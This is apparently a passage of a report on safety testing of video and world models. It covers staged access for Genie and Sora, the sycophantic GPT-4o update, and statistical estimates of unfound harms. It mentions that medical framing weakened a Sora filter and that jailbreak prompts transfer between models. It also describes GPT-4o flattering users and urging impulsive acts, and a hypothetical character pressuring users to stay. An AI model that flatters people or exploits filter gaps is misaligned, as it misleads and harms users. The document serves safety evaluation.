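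Freedom to publish is harder to settle because attackers can use a detailed report to repeat an exploit. Software companies have long protected users by asking researchers to wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, while they fix the flaw. A veto over publication would mainly protect the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes tensions over publication that have already arisen.

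People who test without an invitation also need legal protection. Companies' terms of service often prohibit the requests safety researchers have to make, and some researchers have lost their accounts without warning or appeal. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profits could vouch for the researchers. The proposal is particularly relevant to video because, as the group observed, fear of reprisals may lead researchers to study text instead of more provocative visual material.

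A company's promise can't protect a tester from criminal law, however. Image and video models are especially prone to producing sexual images of children, and in many places possessing such an image is illegal, even as evidence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that few offered guidance on this. Only three allowed anonymous reports.

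Narrow reporting rules can also leave unforeseen risks unreported. Some of the systems accept only security weaknesses or only past incidents, so a tester who discovers an unfamiliar harm in a world model may not find a suitable form. FLARE-AI, the group's own reporting tool, accepts any kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers. Sharing reports this way could be useful for video, because He and colleagues found that prompts that defeat one model often defeat another. The group has tried prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

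## Early access in stages, from trusted testers to the public

Before everyone has the model, trusted testers and staged access give developers a chance to notice problems that red teaming missed. Red teamers try to make a model misbehave, but most users just want to make something with it, and they can run into problems that no attacker would think to cause.

### What ordinary use can reveal

An attacker usually has a specific target, such as getting a violent scene past the filters, but for an ordinary user, what counts as a failure depends on what they are using the model for. For example, a therapist might use a world model to help a patient get over a fear of dogs. The therapist asks for a calm Labrador on a lawn, but after forty seconds the dog runs at the patient, barking. A red teamer would probably record nothing, because no content policy forbids barking, but the session could undo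 weeks of work with that patient.

Users also bring materials and motives that testers rarely have, such as family photographs, deadlines or personal grudges. Four days after Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) described giving the model a Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers from the 1930s. The author moved through the generated scene, turned round and saw convincing period detail behind the camera that Lange had never photographed. A recording of that walk could easily pass for historical evidence. Google could have foreseen this use, since it had advertised both uploaded images and historical settings. But testers trying to get past the filters would not have found the problem, because the filters had nothing to block.

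Ordinary use is a poor substitute for red teaming. The first Sora's red teamers found that prompts with a medical setting weakened a filter against sexual content, which few honest users would have discovered.

### GPT-2 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI made staged release widely known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version at first, then three larger ones over the next nine months. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found the model's articles, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested whether the model could be trained to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, because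 anyone could download the model and keep a copy.

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to a small group in April 2022. It kept the model on its own servers so that it could monitor requests and withdraw people's access. By May it was admitting up to 1,000 people a week, and in September it dropped the waiting list. OpenAI reported in May that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most 15 per 100,000 images. Like the Sora 2 scores, this figure covers only breaches of existing policy.

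OpenAI also stopped users from editing photographs that showed realistic faces. Some users explained how this affected them, including a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL-E to help patients picture their results. OpenAI lifted the restriction in September 2022, after it had improved its detection of misuse. Staged access should work this way, with the company restricting a feature, learning who needs it and why, and removing the restriction after building a safeguard.

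### How Google released Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google's world models have gone through more stages than most video models.

| Date | Model | Who gained access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Genie 3 | A small group of academics and creators | Selected testers only, sessions of a few minutes |
| 29 January 2026 | Genie 3 | Adult subscribers to Google AI Ultra in the US | 60-second sessions, no live changes to the world |
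| 27 October 2026 | Genie 4 | Selected trusted testers | Sessions of about a minute |
| 18 November 2026 | Genie 4 | Eligible AI Ultra subscribers | Sessions of about a minute |
| 19 November 2026 | Genie 4 | Paying developers | Daily quotas, service from US data centres only |

Parker-Holder and Fruchter wanted "interdisciplinary perspectives" from the first group of testers. A small group suits that aim because staff can ask each tester what they were trying to do and what surprised them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that they were exploring how to admit more testers, but they did not give the conditions for doing so.

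The next stage was Project Genie, a web app for subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan. Rivas and colleagues said its purpose was to "better understand how people will use world models". Users had to be at least 18, and Google excluded business accounts. Sessions were shorter than in the research preview, and users could no longer change a world by typing during a session.

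Both limits reduce risk. A 60-second cap gives a scene less time to escalate, and without live edits users can't make it worse by typing. But Google listed the cap among the model's known shortcomings and described live events as "not yet included". It didn't present either limit as a safety measure, so the reason may have been cost or unfinished engineering.

Subscribers could upload images and download recordings of their sessions from the first day. Google's limit on who could make worlds therefore didn't limit who could see them, because one subscriber can post a recording that millions watch. Within days, some recordings attracted attention because they showed worlds that copied well-known video games.

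Google widened access to Project Genie gradually during 2026. By October, the app was available wherever Google sold AI Ultra, according to the help page *Get started with Project Genie*. The Street View locations it offered were all in the United States. This limit applies to the place shown, not to the user, so a subscriber in Berlin can explore a street in Ohio but not one in Berlin. A subscriber in Ohio may be able to explore the street where a former partner lives.

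The help page also explains that users can report problems by flagging a recording and selecting what is wrong with it, or by writing general feedback and attaching a screenshot. Neither gives staff the full record needed to rerun a session, and Google warns that the same prompts can produce a different world. A user reporting something unfamiliar would do better to download the video and describe what led up to the problem.

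When Hadsell and colleagues announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, only selected testers could use it. Google opened it to subscribers on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). In the same update, Google gave Genie 3 three-minute sessions and live events and invited members of the cheaper AI Pro plan to join a waiting list, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

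Subscribers therefore got live edits and speaking characters on the same day. If a character in Genie 4 says something vicious just after an edit, staff have to work out whether the edit, the speech feature or the combination caused it. Google could have added live edits to the silent Genie 3 a few months earlier and watched what people typed. That would have made problems easier to trace, but it might have delayed Genie 4.

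Google announced on 19 November that developers could access Genie 4 through a programming interface and build it into their own products (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reported a price of about $6.05 per minute of video and no free tier. Depending on their payment tier, developers can run two, five or ten sessions at once and make 50, 250 or 1,000 requests a day. At one minute per request, the largest quota would let one customer generate almost 17 hours of footage a day.

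Giving developers access also changes what Google can learn. Google can see the requests, but the user may be playing another company's game and will probably complain to that company. If the company doesn't pass the complaint on, Google may never hear of it.

Google opened access to developers less than 24 hours after opening it to subscribers. It can't have learned much from subscribers in that time, so it had almost certainly scheduled both launches in advance. Developers were a separate group with separate limits, but their access didn't depend on how the subscriber stage had gone.

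### Why the wait fell from 177 days to 22

Google opened Genie 3 to its first subscribers 177 days after announcing it. For Genie 4, the gap was 22 days. These dates alone don't show whether Google cut back on safety work, because they measure only the time between public announcements. Google hasn't said when testers started or how many hours they spent with either model.

The best-supported explanation is that Google already had a product to put Genie 4 into. In August 2025 there was no public app for world models, and Rivas and colleagues describe Project Genie as a dedicated prototype for widening access. By October 2026 the app had an age limit, usage rules and a way to flag recordings. Building the app and these safeguards for the first time could easily have taken months.

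Google had also watched subscribers use Genie 3 for almost ten months. Its filters for starting images and descriptions probably work much the same way for the new model. But that experience was less useful for live edits and characters that talk with users, because subscribers had never had access to either.

A shortage of computing power may have delayed Genie 3. TechSpot linked wider access to Google's infrastructure and capacity, and in October 2026 the help page still warned users that they might have to queue. Google may have had more hardware by the time it released Genie 4. But the price and quotas suggest that capacity was still scarce, so extra hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

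Google released other models quickly that autumn too. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reported that Google's most capable general model went from a select group of cybersecurity defenders to paying users in about two weeks. By that standard, Genie 4's 22 days was normal. OpenAI also sped up. It released the first Sora 298 days after announcing it in February 2024, but announced and released Sora 2 on the same day. These other releases make it less likely that Google rushed Genie 4 in particular, but they don't show that this pace leaves enough time for testing.

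Google may also have done more of its testing before the announcement, but Google DeepMind hasn't said how long its internal safety evaluations took. If they lasted longer than those for Genie 3, total testing could have stayed the same or grown.

Outsiders may also have done less testing. The same number of testers, working at the same rate and only between the announced dates, would have completed about an eighth as many sessions with Genie 4. Google could settle the matter by publishing the number of testers, their start dates and their total hours for each model.

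### Sora 2's invitations and limits

OpenAI took a different approach with Sora 2, which it released on 30 September 2025 through an iPhone app in the United States and Canada. It described the initial access as "limited invitations", but new users received invitations to pass on to friends. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said the app passed a million downloads in under five days. Not everyone who downloaded it had an invitation, but the launch was clearly much larger than a preview for a small group of academics. Developers got access through OpenAI's programming interface on 6 October.

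OpenAI relied more on restricting what users could do. Besides its limits on uploads of videos and pictures of people, it set strict moderation thresholds for content involving minors. Users could still appear in videos by recording themselves as a "character". According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), these users decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time.

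Users could also see every video that included their character, even other users' drafts. This is a good way to find harms, because the person depicted may notice something no filter or reviewer would. If a classmate makes a clip mocking how someone walks, that person will understand it immediately and can delete or report it before it spreads. Google's help page mentions precautions for uploaded photographs of people in Project Genie but describes nothing comparable.

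The companies also set different age limits. Google kept everyone under 18 out of Project Genie, while OpenAI admitted teenagers to Sora with extra restrictions. Adults couldn't start conversations with them, and by default the app limited how long they could scroll without a break. The scrolling limit addresses harm from hours of use, which a filter that checks one clip at a time can't detect. Excluding teenagers is safer in the short term, but Google learns little about how they would use a world model. If it later lowers the age limit, it should admit a small number of them first.

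OpenAI wrote that it continuously updated its filters as it learned about new risks. It didn't name the risks or say how it found them. The company closed Sora in April 2026.

### The artists' protest

OpenAI had tested the first Sora on a smaller group of artists, designers and filmmakers, who got free access from early 2024 and used the model for their own projects. On 26 November 2024, some of them published a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone generate videos through their access. OpenAI suspended the whole early access programme about three hours later.

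In an open letter, the protesters wrote that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion. Artists could share a video only after OpenAI approved it, and the protesters felt the programme was more about publicity than creative work or criticism. They said they did not object to AI as an artistic tool.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists did not have to use Sora or give feedback. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that hundreds of artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to prioritise, and that it would continue to support them with grants and events. OpenAI released Sora to the public 13 days after the protest.

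The approval rule had a reasonable purpose, since OpenAI would not have wanted convincing fake footage to circulate before its safeguards were finished. But it also let the company hold back embarrassing videos and promote attractive ones. OpenAI could have kept control over which videos were released while allowing artists to describe any problems in words.

OpenAI's defence that artists had no duty to give feedback also weakens the case for treating the programme as a safety test. An artist who gets a disturbing clip may delete it and try another prompt. A company that wants to learn about such clips has to ask for reports, make reporting easy and preferably pay artists for their time.

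The leak also exposed a general weakness of early access. OpenAI had chosen its testers individually, yet a few of them gave the public access for three hours. A company should therefore assume that some early users will share their access, and shouldn't give them a version that it would be unwilling to have public for a few hours.

### Who is missing from the early groups

Developers tend to pick testers who already like their products, and they are unlikely to invite someone who dislikes AI. Gizmodo quoted a post by someone with early access to Project Genie, who thanked Google DeepMind and called the model unlike any other of its kind. The praise may have been sincere, but testers who hope to be invited again have the same reason to go easy on the company as paid red teamers.

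Paying subscribers are less beholden to the company than trusted testers are, and Gizmodo noted that some complained about Project Genie's slow response. But the price limited who could take part. The required subscription cost $250 a month in early 2026, according to TechSpot, and by November it started at $100, as Keverenge reported. People who can pay that much for an experimental product, or whose employers can, aren't typical of the eventual public.

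Neither group includes many of the people a model is likely to harm. A woman whose former partner uploads her photograph is not a user, so she can't flag the result and may never learn that it exists. As with red teaming, a developer could invite teachers, carers and people who work with stalking victims to look for problems that affect the people they support.

Early users also tend to behave well. A paying subscriber has given Google a name and a card number, which discourages serious misuse. Techniques for getting round filters take time to develop and spread. A low rate of abuse in the first month is therefore weak evidence that abuse will still be low in the sixth, when more people have access and instructions are easy to find. A few hundred people will probably miss a problem that affects one user in 10,000, even if they look carefully.

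Commercial pressure makes it harder to act on what developers learn at each stage. By the time Google's staff were reviewing Genie 4's first weeks with subscribers, AI Pro members were on a waiting list and developers were paying by the minute. Delaying the next release would disappoint people who had been told to expect it. A vague concern, such as a tester's feeling that the characters are too good at persuading people to keep playing, probably won't be enough to delay a launch.

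A company can resist this pressure by writing down the conditions for the next stage before the current one starts. It could require, for example, that staff have watched a random sample of 1,000 sessions, that every serious finding has been resolved, and that engineers can switch off any new feature within an hour. If any condition wasn't met, the company would delay the launch unless a named person decided to go ahead anyway. Google has published no such conditions for Genie, and OpenAI's launch statements for Sora 2 don't include any.

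A small group of testers can't reveal how a large one will behave, so a company that insisted on certainty would never get past the first stage. This is a good reason to widen access with some questions still open, provided the company can reverse the decision. It can withdraw a feature from a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall videos people have already downloaded.

### What companies disclose

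Google DeepMind thanks Genie 4's trusted testers and early users for their feedback but doesn't report anything they found. Rivas and colleagues credit testers with discovering new ways to use Genie 3 but give no example. These statements show that outsiders used the models, but not whether they found any risks.

OpenAI's system card for the first Sora reports that more than 300 users in over 60 countries made over 500,000 requests in nine months. These users found that visible watermarks got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying customers download videos without them while keeping identifying data in the file. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allowed.

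OpenAI relaxed its rules in response to both of these lessons. The card also says that early access revealed areas that needed stricter controls, but it doesn't name them, so readers learn more about what annoyed the artists than about any dangers they found.

The public record doesn't show what Genie 4's testers found, which makes it hard to judge how well early access works. The testers may have found nothing, found a dozen new problems that Google fixed before November, or reported problems that Google decided to accept. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 22 days was enough or whether red teaming would have been a better use of the time. Other developers can't learn from the testers' discoveries either, and may find the same problems only after their own users run into them.

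Companies could give outsiders much more evidence about early access without publishing instructions for misuse. For each stage, they could report the number of users and hours of use, the number of problems that no existing rule covered, and the changes they made as a result. OpenAI's academic partners published their research on GPT-2 in 2019, which gave outsiders more to check than Google has released from Genie 4's early access.

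## Judging a new finding and estimating what remains unfound

A tester's report usually describes one session, and the developer has to work out whether what happened was a fluke or a harm that needs a new rule. Suppose a tester of a world model with speaking characters uploads a photograph of her late grandmother's kitchen. The model adds an old woman at the stove. When the tester moves towards the door, the woman starts to cry and begs her not to leave. The company has rules on violence and nudity but none on characters who pressure users to stay.

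### From one session to a decision

Staff first try to reproduce the scene. If they have a full record of the session, including the random noise it started from, they can replay it to confirm the report. They then keep the photograph and the key presses but change the noise to see whether the plea appears again.

One rerun isn't enough to tell whether a finding will recur. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe images, researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% produced one every time, and 40% did so only sometimes. About 15.6% of all the images were unsafe, so a single run of a prompt picked at random from those that ever failed would have produced a safe image nearly two thirds of the time. If a failure appears in 10% of sessions, staff need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again, because the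 chance of missing it in all 29 is 0.9^29, or just under 5%.

Next, staff change one thing about the session at a time. They might try a stranger's kitchen, a younger character, or a user who explains that she has to catch a train. If the plea appears only with family photographs, a limit on uploads might be enough. If any character pleads when a user approaches an exit, the problem is much broader, and the model may have learned the behavior from films, where characters often beg someone not to leave.

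Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording of a request could change a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer by a factor of a hundred or more. A rate measured on one version of the kitchen is therefore weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

To estimate that rate, the company needs a large sample of ordinary sessions, and usually an AI judge to go through them. It then has to correct for the judge's mistakes. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) does this for image models by comparing an automatic judge with human labels on a smaller set. To take an invented example, suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 sessions. People check 100 of the flagged sessions and confirm 40, then check 200 of the others and find one plea that the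 judge missed. The estimated number of pleas is

300 × 40/100 + 9,700 × 1/200 = 120 + 48.5 ≈ 169,

or 1.7% of sessions. More than a quarter of that estimate rests on a single missed case, so people should check more of the unflagged sessions before anyone relies on it.

Developers need to judge severity separately from frequency. A rate of 1.7% would hardly matter if the character only mispronounced the user's name. Most users might shrug off the plea too, but someone who had lost her grandmother a month earlier might not, and a bereavement counsellor could judge this better than an engineer. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports severity, reproducibility, novelty and false alarms as separate measures. This is sensible because a single combined score can rate a rare but disastrous failure the same as a frequent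 minor one.

The company should also compare what the model makes possible with what people could already do. For example, a text chatbot can already play a dead relative and beg the user to stay, but a world model adds her face, voice and kitchen. Google made this kind of comparison for Veo 3 and found that its deepfakes were harder to control than those from dedicated tools, especially what the people in them said.

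Comparisons with existing tools can understate the risk of a new model, however. Most people who act on impulse won't spend a day learning a dedicated tool, but they might still use a video app. The baseline also rises with each more harmful release. If five developers in turn each release a model 10% more harmful than the last, each can call the increase small, but the fifth model is 61% more harmful than the starting point.

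If the finding still matters, the company writes a rule that someone who never saw the original scene could turn into a test. The rule might forbid characters to use distress, guilt or threats to discourage a user from ending a session, unless the user has asked for such a scene. The exception lets people rehearse a difficult goodbye or write a tearful one. The safeguard could be further training, a filter on the characters' speech, or an instruction to the second model that plans the scene.

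Staff then retest with the original cases, new cases from someone who hasn't seen the fix, and harmless scenes that the fix might spoil. The work on concept-level risk, for example, measures whether a safeguard makes 20 harmless concepts appear less often. The retest also has to be large enough. If characters pleaded in 2% of sessions before the fix, 100 sessions without pleading afterwards would be weak evidence that it worked, because that would happen 13% of the time even if the fix did nothing. With 150 sessions, that chance falls to 5%.

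The company can now release the model, restrict it or delay it. If the fix works for most characters but not for those based on photographs, the company could release the model with speech disabled in scenes that start from uploaded pictures of people. If the harm is severe and no safeguard or restriction works, it should delay the release. At Google, a council makes this decision for video models. Whoever decides should record the reasons, especially if they accept a risk that testers wanted to fix.

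### How GPT-4o's update passed its review

A company can also make the wrong release decision after its own testers have sensed a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. GPT-4o is a language model, but few companies have described a mistaken release decision in this much detail.

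OpenAI ran fixed tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, along with safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users. Expert staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. This report counts a harm as known if there is a rule against it, even without a test, so sycophancy was a known risk rather than an unforeseen one.

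OpenAI launched the model on the strength of good numbers, despite a vague unease about it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days meant a lot of exposure. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the trial over the vibe checks.

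The trial was incomplete and, worse, the harm itself probably improved the result. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model will tend to get more approval. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it looked at the same kind of ratings in its trials, so the trial partly tested whether the training had achieved its aim. The grandmother in the kitchen creates a similar problem. If her pleas keep people playing and the company treats longer sessions as a sign of quality, the harm will improve the company's figures.

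A tester's hunch may not normally justify stopping a release. Any change in a familiar model can feel wrong at first, and some of OpenAI's testers were mainly worried about the model's new tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same way before a release that went well, so readers can't tell how reliable such hunches are.

But developers can turn a hunch into a test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the replies that bothered them, written 200 conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the old and new versions went along with it, perhaps in a few days. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch on qualitative evidence, even when the trial results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, for volunteers to give direct feedback before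 launch.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. This is a reason to test the finished combination as well as each change.

### When no trial shows the problem

After a company has dealt with every finding, it still has to decide how much to worry about harms that nobody has found. Three simple calculations can help. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company's tests.

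| Method | Illustrative test result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 15,000 trials, no case of a given harm | At most about 1 case in 5,000 uses |
| Good–Turing | 400 findings, 20 of types seen only once | About 5% of further findings will be of new types |
| Capture–recapture | Two teams find 30 and 24 types, 12 of them in common | 60 types in all, so 18 are still unfound |

The rule of three applies when testers have looked for a harm and never seen it. If each use has a chance p of producing the harm, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is

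(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%. A higher rate would have shown itself in more than 95% of such tests. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The first Sora's red teamers examined 15,000 generations. If that many trials were all clean, the bound would be 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. A million uses could then produce up to 200 cases, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, a company would need three million clean trials. If each were a one-minute session of a world model, watching them all would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

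Red teaming meets none of the three requirements for this calculation: the trials must be a random sample of future use, they must be independent of each other, and the testers must recognise every case.

Red teamers choose what to try, and most try to get past filters. If skilled attackers have failed in 15,000 attempts to produce some harm, the public will probably find it hard too, so the bound may even overstate the risk from attacks. But those attempts provide almost no evidence about a therapist's session with a calm dog, because nobody ran one.

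Testers' attempts also resemble each other. If 300 testers each try one idea 50 times, the 15,000 trials may provide little more information than 300 independent ones. The bound would then be about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. If reviewers notice only half the cases they watch, they would see cases at half the true rate, so the bound doubles whatever the sample size.

Early access offers a much better sample than red teaming. If staff watched 1,000 sessions drawn at random from ordinary subscribers' use and found no pleading characters, they could say that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 sessions contain one. That bound is weaker than 1 in 5,000, but it describes actual use. It applies to the next group of users only if they behave like the first.

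### Problems seen only once

The rule of three applies only to a harm that someone has already named. To estimate how often testing will turn up new types of harm, a developer can use a method I. J. Good published in 1953, which drew on Alan Turing's ideas.

Suppose that testers have 400 findings, which staff have sorted into types, and that 20 of the findings are the only example of their type. Imagine removing one finding from the pile and asking whether the other 399 include its type. For 380 of the findings they do. For the other 20 they don't, so each of those would have been new if it had arrived last. The share of findings that would have been new is

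20/400 = 5%,

and this is also the estimate for the next finding. Among the next 100, staff should expect about five of new types, or slightly fewer, since the supply of undiscovered types shrinks as they find them.

The estimate doesn't show how many types remain or how bad they will be. A 5% chance of something new could come from one fairly common type that testers happened to miss or from thousands of very rare ones.

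With only 400 findings, the 5% is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for a different purpose, gives a guarantee for it. If the findings are independent draws from one unchanging source, then with 95% confidence the true figure lies within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

of the estimate, where N is the number of findings. For N = 400, that is almost 26 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that 30% of further findings will be new. The guarantee covers the worst case and the usual error is much smaller, but a company that wanted to be sure of its figure to within five points would need more than 10,000 findings.

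Red teaming also distorts the count of types seen once. Testers who find a trick tend to repeat it, which adds more examples of familiar types and makes the search look more complete than it is. A contest that pays only for original findings can have the opposite effect, because testers won't bother to report a second example of a type and too many types will appear just once.

The way staff group the findings may matter most. One character cries when the user leaves, another says she will be lonely, and a third offers a present to anyone who stays. If staff treat these as separate types, they have three types seen once each, but if they group them as "pressure to stay", they have one type seen three times. If 12 of the 20 single findings fit into broader types in this way, the estimate falls from 5% to 2% without any further testing. A developer should therefore settle the grouping before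 counting, and preferably publish the result for both a broad and a narrow grouping.

### Comparing two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed this method. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a company can have one team find security flaws, leave them unfixed, and count how many of them a second team also finds.

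Suppose that team A finds 30 types of problem in a video model and team B, working separately, finds 24, of which 12 are also on A's list. Team A has found half of what B found. If B's list is a fair sample of all the problems, A has found half of those too, so the total is

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60.

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different types, which leaves 18.

These numbers are small, so chance could change the estimate a lot. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 59, with a 95% range of roughly 42 to 75. The number still unfound could therefore be between zero and about 33, even if all the assumptions hold.

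The estimate depends mainly on the teams working independently and on every problem being equally easy to find. Two red teams from the same profession, with the same briefing, will tend to think alike, so they will share more findings than independent teams would and the estimate will be too low. At worst, neither team will be able to recognise some problems. If the model also had 40 types of harm that only a stalking victim or a bereavement counsellor would notice, neither team's list would change and the estimate would still be 60, but 58 problems would remain unfound instead of 18.

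The estimate of unfound risks can also be too high. If a manager assigns violence to one team and misinformation to the other, the teams will have few findings in common however thorough they are, which will greatly inflate the estimate.

Grouping is a problem here as well, because someone has to decide which of A's findings match B's. Three more matches would lower the estimated number unfound from 18 to 9, and three fewer would raise it to 35. The matching should be done by someone who doesn't know how the result will affect the launch.

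*Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions planting flaws to learn how many the testers catch. For a video model, engineers could train ten odd behaviours into a test version. If testers found seven of the ten along with 42 real types, this would again suggest a total of 60 real types. But engineers can plant only problems they can imagine, which are likely to be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

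### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three counts all clean trials the same, even if the model came close to failing in some of them. A language model might refuse a dangerous question 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses such small probabilities of answering to predict what will happen when a model gets many more questions than anyone could test.

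The method has five steps:

1. Define the behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each of several hundred test questions, estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour.
3. Turn each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least that high.
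5. Extend the line to the number of questions the model will get after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for floods and other rare events. The highest values of many random quantities tend to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.1% chance (p) of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in questions, so the forecast risk keeps rising.

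| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their set-ups for predicting the riskiest question, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in those set-ups was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical method was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the new method underestimated it 34% of the time.

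Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but rather artificial. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest question would get a harmful answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The forecasts assume that future questions will be like the test questions. Attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption, as will users who find a new purpose for the model. The largest deployments in the study were also small by commercial standards, because checking forecasts for millions of questions would have cost too much.

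The method's first step requires the developer to define the behaviour, which is the main obstacle for unforeseen risks. The method could help with the grandmother's plea only once the tester had reported it.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for such estimates. Angell and colleagues first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. The language model Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

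Since nobody can sample every request 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues altered the model to make harmful answers more common and then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a case. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also used extreme value theory to predict risks for requests they hadn't tested. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this approach needs some examples of the failure to begin with, which can be very hard to get. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that Jones and colleagues' forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate.

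All of this work is on language models and agents built from them, and there seems to be no published extension to images or video. The closest counterpart for images is probably *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which generates ten images for each of 4,703 prompts and calculates the share that are unsafe. It then repeatedly draws 25 prompts at random and records the worst of them. This measures the worst prompts in the set but doesn't predict what a larger set would contain.

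Extending the method looks possible in principle, because *No Safe Dose* found that many image prompts fail only some of the time, and the method relies on that kind of probability. Cost is a bigger difficulty. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence it might write, so one calculation can replace thousands of samples. Video models don't offer a comparable shortcut, so a developer would have to generate clips and judge them. A hundred one-minute sessions for each of 1,000 starting prompts would cost about $605,000 at the price Google charges developers for Genie 4, though Google's own costs are presumably lower. Errors by the AI judge would matter too, because the forecast depends on only the ten highest scores, and a few false alarms could change it completely.

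### The EU's code of practice

The most detailed official guidance on finding and judging such risks comes from the EU. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

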